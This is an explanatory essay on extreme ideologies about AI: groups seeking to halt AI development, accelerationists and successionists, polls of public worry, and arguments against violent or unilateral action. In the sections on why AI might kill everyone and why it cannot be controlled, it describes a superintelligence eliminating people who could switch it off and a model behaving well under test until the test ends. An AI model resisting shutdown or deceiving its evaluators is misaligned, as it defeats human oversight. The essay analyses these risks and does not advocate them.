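# Extreme ideologies about AI and how they spread

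## What counts as an extreme position on AI

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people disagree sharply about whether they should continue. Some fear an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and want governments to stop the work everywhere. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want AI development to go as fast as possible. Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Fatalists believe the outcome is fixed, so nothing they do makes a difference.

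The word "extreme" can describe what somebody wants or what they are prepared to do to get it, and people tend to confuse the two meanings.

### Demands and means

Positions on AI can be roughly classified by their demands and their means. A radical demand calls for a drastic change in AI policy, such as a worldwide ban or unrestricted acceleration, regardless of the methods its supporters use. Radical means are methods outside ordinary lawful politics, from peaceful lawbreaking to sabotage and attacks on people.

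| Demand | Lawful politics | Civil disobedience | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | PauseAI; the Sanders–Casar proposal in Congress | Stop AI's protests at OpenAI | The attempted firebombing of Sam Altman's home, April 2026 |
| Accelerate AI | e/acc's online campaigning | No well-known case | No well-known case |
| Hand over to AI | Richard Sutton's 2023 talk "AI Succession" | No well-known case | No well-known case |
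| Do nothing | A truck driver's remark to a reporter | Does not arise | Does not arise |

Only the "stop" row is full. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma started in the Netherlands in 2023, lobbies and demonstrates but rejects lawbreaking. Stop AI's founders left PauseAI to practise civil disobedience, which means openly and peacefully breaking the law in protest. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organisation, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she had thrown them out over this. The two groups had much the same goal but disagreed about methods, and both condemned the attack on the home of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

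Elected legislators can also call for drastic measures, such as a ban, through ordinary legislation. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to forbid "superintelligent" AI, meaning programs able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. The bill would also halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules.

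The example in the "hand over" row is a calm lecture in which Sutton, a leading computer scientist, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and shouldn't resist it. The "do nothing" row has a more ordinary example. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, brings up the film *Terminator* and adds, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Nobody would call Theusch an extremist, but his passing remark expresses a view that a committed fatalist holds as a doctrine.

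The other cells are probably empty because accelerationists have had little need of radical means. The companies are already building AI, and President Trump opposes a slowdown. People who are getting what they want from lawful politics seldom turn to civil disobedience. So the empty cells are weak evidence about the character of accelerationists, and no evidence about the harm their programme might do, since a person can approve of the end of humanity without breaking the law.

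A serious objection to separating demands from means so sharply is that one may lead to the other. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who follows the anti-AI groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned in the same article against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. Both can be right, because Weiss-Blatt is describing what radicalizes people and Lubrano is describing how to classify groups. Weiss-Blatt's claim needs evidence about how particular people came to act.

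### Some terms

An ideology is a connected set of beliefs about how the world works and how it ought to work, from which people derive a programme. People can spread one part of an ideology without the rest. For example, many people repeat the claim that AI will kill everyone without holding, or even having heard, the reasoning behind it. Such a claim is a meme, a word the biologist Richard Dawkins coined in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as a slogan, story or argument, that people copy from one another. A movement is a lasting network of people who share ideas and act together to bring about or prevent a change.

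Radicalization is the process by which a person or group comes to accept increasingly radical means. Someone who moves from petitions to sit-ins has radicalized a little and may never go further. Extremism combines certainty, hatred of an out-group, and a readiness to use any means, so a radical demand alone is not extremism.

### A test for fanaticism

That definition of extremism closely follows a test from Althaus and co-authors, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They looked for what Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism had in common and settled on a "fanatical triad":

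- Absolute certainty, both about the facts and about morality. The fanatic has found an infallible authority and treats doubt as evil.
- Tribal hatred. Humanity divides into a sacred "us" and an irredeemable "them", and "them" may include anyone who disputes part of the creed.
- Any means necessary. The stakes are so high that they justify every method, including brutal violence.

They prefer the word "fanaticism" because "extremism" usually refers to movements at the edge of society, and they worry just as much about fanatics who run a state.

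They think the most dangerous form requires high levels of all three. They imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who holds Nazi beliefs but adjusts them in proportion to the evidence, so he could still be persuaded to give them up. Someone without hatred has no motive for mass harm, and even the most hateful person won't act on their beliefs if they are unwilling to use violence.

Two invented speakers show how this applies to AI. Ruth wants every government to outlaw the training of larger AI models and send inspectors to shut down any data centre that disobeys. She puts the chance of human extinction at 70%, but says she would lower that figure if there were a reliable way to check an AI system's goals. She thinks a friend who works at Anthropic is badly mistaken, and she still has dinner with him. She would block a gate and go to jail for it, but she wouldn't hurt the guard. Her demand is about as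 radical as any, but she isn't a fanatic on any of the three counts.

Colin wants a licensing law. He says that the matter is settled, that anyone who asks for evidence is paid by the AI companies, that everyone who works for them, including the receptionists, is a murderer, and that anything that stops them is justified. Colin meets all three conditions, although a parliamentary committee would find his demand unremarkable. If he said the same things about regulators and demanded deregulation, he would be a fanatical accelerationist.

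Most real people fall somewhere between Ruth and Colin, so Althaus and co-authors treat each component as a matter of degree. They also distinguish fanaticism from strong moral conviction, using the example of Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. King also broke the law, peacefully and in public, so someone can be in the middle column of the map and still fail the test.

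The hatred component seems harder to justify than the other two. Mass killing does seem to require an enemy whom the killers despise, but a lone attacker may not need to hate his target. Someone who believes that an executive is about to end the world might try to kill him with regret, to defend everyone else. Such a person would not meet the test for an extreme position but would still be dangerous.

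Another objection comes from the tradition of Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, German philosophers whose work was shaped by fascism. They held that great harm can also come from calm, efficient administration that passes for reason. A critic in this tradition would want the business plans of AI companies scrutinized as closely as the protesters outside. Althaus and co-authors can partly answer this, because they designed their concept to cover creeds that have become mainstream, but a test for zealotry will always tend to miss dangers created by people who aren't zealots.

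The case for taking the triad seriously is historical. The authors attribute 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, or about 174 million, to fanatical actors, though they admit that their classification involved debatable judgment calls. Nationalist, communist and religious ideologies dominate their count, so the figure is a reason to watch for the three traits in any movement, but it doesn't show how common they are among people with strong views on AI.

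### Where the ideas came from

The wish to destroy machines before they take over is older than the computer. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist. Butler argued that machines evolve much as animals do, only faster, because people breed them, and that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He called for immediate war to the death against every machine, and added that if his readers thought such a war impossible, this proved that their servitude had already begun. The letter thus contains both the demand to stop the machines and the fatalist reply that it is too late. It is hard to say how seriously Butler meant any of it. Two years later he published the contrary view, that machines are extra limbs for humans.

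The modern argument starts with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

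Accelerationists and people who want to stop AI both build on this argument. They differ over how much weight to put on Good's proviso, and Good seems to have changed his mind about it. He opened the paper by saying human survival depended on building the machine early. James Barrat, in *Our Final Invention* (2013), reported that Good later suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

The best-known source of successionism is *Mind Children* (1988), by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the world as children do while their parents step back. In the 1990s enthusiasts discussed such ideas on mailing lists, notably that of the Extropians, who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. One participant, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI sooner. Within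 a few years he had concluded that such a machine wouldn't be benevolent by default, and he shifted the institute's focus to the danger. His essays, on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on the forum LessWrong, became founding texts for people who worry about AI risk. He now argues for an international halt to AI development. The camps that want to stop AI and to speed it up therefore share the premise that machines could surpass humans, and they grew partly out of the same social circles.

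### How the line moves

"Extreme" in everyday use means far from what most people accept, and what most people accept can change quickly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

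On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, and he committed Anthropic to the evaluators whatever its rivals did. ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs a rival laboratory, posted "Dario is right". Earlier that month the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned with a blunter warning that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported.

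The agreement was far from complete. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, the Los Angeles Times reported. Amodei's request was also much milder than a ban. Demanding a worldwide ban is still radical, but calling for a slower pace no longer marks someone as an outsider, as it might have in 2023. Colin's result on the fanaticism test would be the same then as now.

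### How common worry is

In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast in the US, 8% said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace was about right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error was 2.9 points. Majorities in both parties said "too fast", with a higher share among Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%).

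In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults with results from 30 September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, which is fairly close to PauseAI's platform. Another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that the public would rather slow AI than stop it.

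The results depend a lot on wording, and "could potentially threaten" is a low bar. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The gap between 46% and 73% may come from three years of news or from the harsher wording, so it isn't evidence of a trend.

Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 (under slightly different wording) and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by August 2023 and was 52% again in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. Overall concern has been flat for three years, though it has kept rising among people under 30. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward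 AI* (2026) shows a similar age pattern, with the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who think AI does more harm than good rising from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

In Russia, younger people are less worried than older people about losing control of AI. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) (roughly, "Most Russians call the threat of losing control of AI real") reported an online survey of 1,800 adults from early November 2026. Asked whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated, 59% called them definitely or probably justified. The share was 49% among those under 30 and 68% among those over 60.

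None of this means that people are deeply worried. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, yet only 6% of voters put AI among their two top issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Perhaps many respondents don't quite mean what they say about extinction, or perhaps, like Theusch, they see nothing they could do. Nearly three in four American adults report some fear of AI, so fear alone can't explain why a very few people turn to violence.

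## The argument for stopping AI by drastic means

The people who most want to stop AI argue that machines far more capable than humans will arrive soon, that such machines would probably kill everyone, and that nobody knows how to control them. They conclude that governments must halt AI development everywhere.

Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of this argument. He didn't sign the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that six months was better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He and Nate Soares, president of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, but only about a superintelligence built with methods and knowledge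 like today's.

### Superhuman AI is coming soon

Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to a date. Stop AI, the group that blockaded OpenAI, relies much more on dates. Its proposal for a ban includes forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outdoes any one person in every field. Musk said in November 2023 that AGI was less than three years away, and in April 2024 that it would come the next year. Altman answered "AGI" when asked in late 2024 what excited him about 2025.

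Few people would say that AGI arrived in 2025, and executives who are raising money have a reason to promise it early. Stop AI responds to failed forecasts by arguing that it's fine if five years pass without AGI, but if it comes next year and nobody has stopped it, there is no second chance. This would be a good argument if waiting did no harm, but Stop AI wants a permanent ban. If it is wrong, the world would lose everything AGI might ever have done for medicine or for poor countries. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* thought that delays to life-extension research alone could lead to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. That is an enthusiast's guess, but a ban would surely do some harm.

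Researchers as a group have expected AGI later than the executives have. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the forecast date for the same question had been 2060, so researchers' opinions were moving quickly towards the activists' view, and the survey is now three years old.

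People's beliefs about when superhuman AI will arrive probably affect how they want to stop it more than whether they want to. Someone who expects it in thirty years can spend ten of them negotiating a treaty, while someone who expects it next year may decide that lawful politics is too slow.

### It would probably kill everyone

Programmers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its behaviour scores well in training, rather than by specifying what it should want. They only partly understand the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness, and people then invented calorie-free sweeteners. The process may likewise give an AI system wants that served it well during training but lead to quite different behaviour once it has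 more options.

Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, more computers and nobody able to interfere. So a superintelligence could kill people without hating them. It might use up what they live on, or get rid of them because they could switch it off or build a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose such a conflict much as a novice loses to a chess grandmaster, where the result is easy to predict even though nobody can say in advance which move will win.

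One way to attack the argument is to multiply the probabilities of its steps. If it needs four things to be true, and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the conclusion is 41% likely, well short of certainty that everyone dies. Yudkowsky has called this style of reasoning a fallacy, because people can make anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps, and they tend to forget other routes to the same outcome. He has a point that 41% might be too low, but this doesn't justify a figure like 99%.

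Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of the large technology companies. The researchers left out books and blogs, where they acknowledge most of the debate happens, so their findings apply more to the academic literature than to Yudkowsky.

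One LessWrong commenter objected that no existing argument is rigorous enough to justify saying flatly that everyone will die. Another asked whether the first would demand the same caveats from a company that promised to build AGI and assumed people would be alive afterwards. Presumably both claims need the caveats. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. Taken at face value, 5% of 8 billion people is 400 million expected deaths, so a person can reject Yudkowsky's certainty and still find a strong case for caution.

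### Nobody can control it

Yudkowsky argued that people could not learn from a serious failure with superhuman AI, as they do in most fields, because the first one would leave nobody to learn from it. It took more than sixty years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half that time, or thirty years or more. Slashdot's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need To Shut It All Down* (2023) reproduced a passage in which he added that the field would have to close the next day if it had to meet the standards for an ordinary road bridge.

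Experiments on weaker systems give only limited evidence of how stronger ones will behave. A system too weak to take over can't show what it would do if it were able to, and a more capable one might recognize the test and behave well until it's over.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued the opposite in the essay "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023). Developers can inspect and change every number inside an AI system, correct each of its responses, and rerun it thousands of times, and no parent or government has ever had that much control over a person. Evolution didn't have it either, so they think the comparison with sweeteners fails. Critics usually reply that developers can inspect the numbers without understanding them. The central disagreement is whether methods that work on today's systems will keep working on a system that is cleverer than the people supervising it. Good behaviour from current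 systems is some, but not conclusive, evidence that they will.

Stop AI makes a stronger claim, that no experiment could ever show that AGI will stay safe forever. No experiment could show that about a bridge or a vaccine either. Higher stakes can justify demanding more proof, but a standard that nothing could meet rules out AGI whatever the evidence. Stop AI also wants a new federal agency whose members "must believe the AI Control Problem is impossible to solve". This requirement would exclude anyone willing to recognize a solution if one were found. It comes fairly close to the "absolute certainty" in the fanaticism test, although it concerns a single technical question.

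### So every country must stop

Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lower that cap as methods improve, and track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement started building a cluster, he wrote, the others should fear war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also argued that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the limit for unmonitored hardware could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

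Readers immediately argued about whether this was a call for violence. One commenter on LessWrong said it wasn't, since treaties with clear limits make war less likely and all treaties are backed by force. Another replied that bombing a country that never signed has nothing to do with enforcing an agreement. It seems fair to say the proposal calls for violence, in the sense that a speech in favour of invading Iraq did. It's still very different from urging readers to attack a building, because governments would debate the policy, announce it in advance and answer for it afterwards.

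In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the article, a commenter cited two Israeli air strikes as precedents. One destroyed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and the other a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and neither led to a war. Another commenter pointed out that both times a nuclear power had struck a country without nuclear weapons. China, the most obvious country to hold out, has nuclear weapons.

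A third commenter there thought the plan made sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, and that it was "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20%. But the commenter left out what matters most, how much the threat of airstrikes would reduce the danger. Someone could be sure of doom and still expect the threat only to raise the risk of nuclear war.

Stop AI's terms are also harsher because it wants to destroy every general-purpose model as capable as GPT-4 and eventually forbid anyone to train a neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all modern AI, with more than 10¹² operations. A phone can perform that many in about a second, so the rule would outlaw most of the machine learning of the past twenty years, including ordinary translation and speech recognition. The limit may be a mistake, because it is a total number of operations but the proposal compares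 it with the speed of IBM's Watson computer. But Stop AI does accept that a fast phase-out could cause infrastructure to collapse, and says this would be better than extinction.

A ban doesn't have to depend on certainty. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* cites a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure appears to come from a different question, in which only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. A favourable poll also isn't enough, because enforcing a ban takes sustained willingness, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out in the journal *Philosophy of AI*.

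### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. The group tries to stay out of party politics, and it lets its members use AI in their work to avoid "purity spirals". Its first protest took place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and its largest funder is the Future of Life Institute, Goldman reported.

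Protesters who march with PauseAI agree to a code of conduct that requires them to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law, and report threatening behaviour to organizers or the police. Under a rule called "Action over doom", they also agree to concentrate on solutions, which the group thinks will make people more hopeful and more likely to join. Its British branch has had some success with politicians, 63 of whom signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of failing to keep its safety commitments. *One year of PauseAI UK*, an organizer's account of his own campaign, partly credits the letter for DeepMind's later decision to let the government's AI Security Institute test a model before release.

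Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Reichstadter had long practised civil disobedience for other causes. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Stop AI hopes to get 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, to protest peacefully. It takes this threshold from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns to overthrow governments.

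The group's rules allow lawbreaking but forbid violence. In its proposal, the group wrote "We will never turn violent" and promised to condemn anyone who does. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organizer announced a sit-in at OpenAI's gate for 21 October 2024 and said the group refused to work with activists whose plans were not peaceful. A year later, Kirchner reportedly proposed giving up nonviolence.

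On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police said they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*.

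That September Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the existential risk and call for an end to AI development. Amodei didn't respond, and Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because, he said, his body was starting to shut down (Gazetteer SF, *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026). Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office the same month and stopped sooner. They asked only that DeepMind promise to stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors did the same.

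The court cases brought more attention. In November 2025 a member of the activists' defence team served Altman a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, but a judge quashed it the next month. Levy (2025) reported for the radio station KALW that Reichstadter said outside the courthouse, "I'm willing to do whatever it nonviolently takes." In early December Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly breaking an order to stay away from OpenAI. Stop AI has since said it removed both founders in 2025, although Gazetteer SF still described Reichstadter as affiliated with the group in 2026.

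Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher, was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses a crime if it prevented a greater harm, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for her. The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts, but the judge then dismissed, on free-speech grounds, the count of interfering with a business. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail, would serve seven of them, would do 128 hours of community service to cover her fines, and had to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI. She entered jail on 14 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*.

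The group has since turned to City Hall, where Kaufmyn hopes to win over the city's supervisors. About 20 people came to the press conference after her sentencing, far short of 12 million.

### From total stakes to any means

The necessity defence is a cautious legal version of the idea that a great enough danger can excuse an otherwise wrongful act. In California the defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that she had no adequate lawful alternative, and that her act didn't create a greater danger than the one it averted. Someone reasoning privately about how to prevent the end of the world can decide to act without checking whether any of these conditions hold. Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs an organization for people working on AI risk, told reporters after the Altman attack that arguments about such high stakes can be misread as a justification for extreme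 action (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*).

The misreading often takes the form of an expected-value calculation, which multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. Suppose a man believes that an act of sabotage has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the lives of all 8 billion people. By his calculation, the sabotage would save an expected 8,000 lives, so he may think it justified even if it kills ten people.

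But the act could backfire. It might discredit everyone working on safety, or push AI development into secret military laboratories. If the chance that it causes an extinction that wouldn't otherwise have happened is two in a million, the expected loss is 16,000 lives and the net value is minus 8,000. The man can't know whether he is doing good or harm unless he can tell one in a million from two in a million, in a situation that has never arisen before. Nobody can estimate either figure, so the ten deaths are the only part of the calculation he can be reasonably sure of.

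If he also counts all the people who might live in the future, the answer is still negative, because the possible gain and the possible loss grow by the same factor.

Lawful campaigns might backfire too, and nobody can put a number on that risk either. PauseAI may be doing harm, for all anyone knows. But starting a petition doesn't require killing anyone, and if it turns out to be a mistake, other people can argue against it and reverse it.

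### The unilateralist's curse

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" (2016). Suppose that several well-meaning people could each take some drastic step alone, and that the step is a bad idea. Each person judges it separately, and someone will take the step if even one of them mistakenly decides it is a good idea.

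If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding that the act is worthwhile, the chance that all of them refrain is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 63%. With 500 people it is over 99%. Because one person's mistake is enough, the act can happen even if almost everyone in the group is careful.

In practice, people in the same movement read the same essays, so their judgments aren't independent. This makes it less likely that anyone makes a mistake, but if one person does, many others will probably make the same one.

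Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgment of the others, for example by acting only if most of the group would approve. A person might also ask why nobody else has done it. If hundreds of people share his fears and his information but have held back, he has probably missed something. This advice could also silence a lone person who is right, such as a whistleblower whose colleagues all prefer to keep quiet. But the case for deferring to others is stronger for a killing, which nobody can undo, than for whistleblowing, which mostly releases information that others can check.

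The unilateralist's curse also gives people who want to stop AI one of their better arguments. If building a superintelligence would be a disaster, and five companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it's safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them builds it. The reasoning against sabotage by one person therefore also supports binding rules to keep any one developer from acting alone.

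### Opposition to violence among people who expect extinction

Yudkowsky argued against this kind of private calculation long before he wrote for TIME. In a 2008 essay, "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", he wrote that people evolved to find sincere, high-minded reasons for seizing power, so anyone who concludes that they must break a basic moral rule for the greater good should distrust that conclusion. In 2022, when he was close to despair about AI, he told readers that no extreme and unethical act would save the world, because of how such acts turn out in practice.

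A critic on LessWrong remarked that Yudkowsky's objections to individual violence seem to be mostly that it doesn't work. If that were his only objection, it would not deter someone who thought he had found an exception. The 2008 essay offers a stronger defence, since it predicts that people will think they have found exceptions and tells them to keep to the rule anyway. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* avoids the problem by putting morality first. It says that attacks like those on Altman run against the group's aims, but that above all they are "morally wrong".

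There is also a strong practical case against murder. A company can replace a dead chief executive within days, and its competitors would carry on in the meantime. A worldwide halt would need cooperation from governments that distrust each other, and probably from many people inside the AI companies, and murder would frighten off both.

This may seem inconsistent in a man who is willing to bomb data centres, but a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum drew a reasonable distinction between taking extreme action and recommending it to governments. People who know that their views are far from those of most experts should be very wary of taking extreme action, however carefully they have thought it through. Recommending it to governments is much less dangerous, because governments also hear from everyone else, whereas a saboteur acts without that check.

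### Whether the reasoning invites abuse

Some critics trace the problem back to the habit of weighing everything against the whole human future. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that, on a cautious estimate of how many people might ever live, cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, a former member of the movement and now one of its harshest critics, argues that anyone who takes such calculations seriously could justify almost any atrocity. Peter Singer, a utilitarian whose work helped inspire effective altruism, raised a similar worry in "The Hinge of History" (2021). He wrote that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Singer didn't accuse people now worried about extinction of wanting atrocities, but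 he noted that Marx hadn't foreseen those crimes.

The historical comparison is suggestive, but it could be made against any cause with high enough stakes, including preventing nuclear war. A closer case is Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who funded AI safety work. In 2022 he told an interviewer that, with some caveats, he would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. The following year a jury convicted him of fraud. It's hard to say whether his philosophy led to the fraud or only made it look principled.

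Defenders of the study of existential risk reply that its leading authors reject the inference. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord tells readers who want to help not to act unilaterally or become fanatical. William MacAskill likewise argues against violating people's rights for the sake of the long-term future. Torres could answer that such warnings are hard to reconcile with the expected-value calculations, and that a reader may accept the calculations but ignore the warnings. That is a real danger, but it is an objection to unlimited expected-value reasoning and doesn't change the evidence about AI. Ruth can consistently put the risk of extinction at 70% and be unwilling to hurt the guard.

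## The case for accelerating AI or letting it replace humanity

Effective accelerationists and successionists also think the stakes are enormous, but they fear delay more than speed. Many people who want fast, lightly regulated AI development do not want AI to replace humanity.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounted that some of his peers liked it and others asked what it was. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. E/acc is unrelated to the neo-Nazi "accelerationism" that seeks social collapse. In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the chip company Extropic.

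### The argument from physics

The movement's founding text, from July 2022, is a set of notes by Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy, which mostly means waste heat.
2. Living things do this, and intelligence helps them do it better.
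3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whichever of these organisms uses them best.
4. The universe therefore leans towards bigger and smarter civilizations.
5. People should help the process along, which Jezos and bayeslord call following the "will of the universe".

The first step comes from the physicist Jeremy England, who called the idea dissipative adaptation. A LessWrong writer went through England's equations in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* and found no mistakes in them, but also very little support for e/acc. England had started from a 1999 result by Gavin Crooks, which in simplified form is:

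probability of a process ÷ probability of the same process in reverse = e^ΔS

ΔS is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. A billiard ball slows down because friction turns its motion into heat in the cloth. For the ball to roll back by itself, all that heat would have to gather and push it, so the ratio is enormous.

England used this to compare two possible end states of a system that receives useful energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. Which state is more likely depends on how close each is to thermal equilibrium, how easily it could revert, how much energy it dissipates on average, and how consistently it does so. The e/acc argument relies on the amount of dissipation, but that determines which state is more likely only if the other factors are equal.

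Even then, life may not dissipate more energy than lifeless matter. The LessWrong writer imagined sealing off a tree so that only light and heat could get in or out. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and later burns the sugar, so the energy ends up as heat, just as it would if the light had fallen on bare soil. Mercury receives roughly as much solar energy in total as the Earth and turns it into heat without any life. A forest absorbs more light than sand, but so would black paint. And the universe as a whole, which Jezos and bayeslord want to draw conclusions about, has no known outside source of energy, so England's equations don't apply to it.

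Even if the physics were right, the last step of the argument would fail, because it infers how people ought to act from how the world is. Nature killed a large share of children before modern medicine, and few people think doctors were wrong to interfere. A commenter under Jezos and bayeslord's notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil. Urging people to obey a law of physics is also odd, because an outcome that is certain doesn't need their help. If people can prevent the outcome, they need a reason to let it happen.

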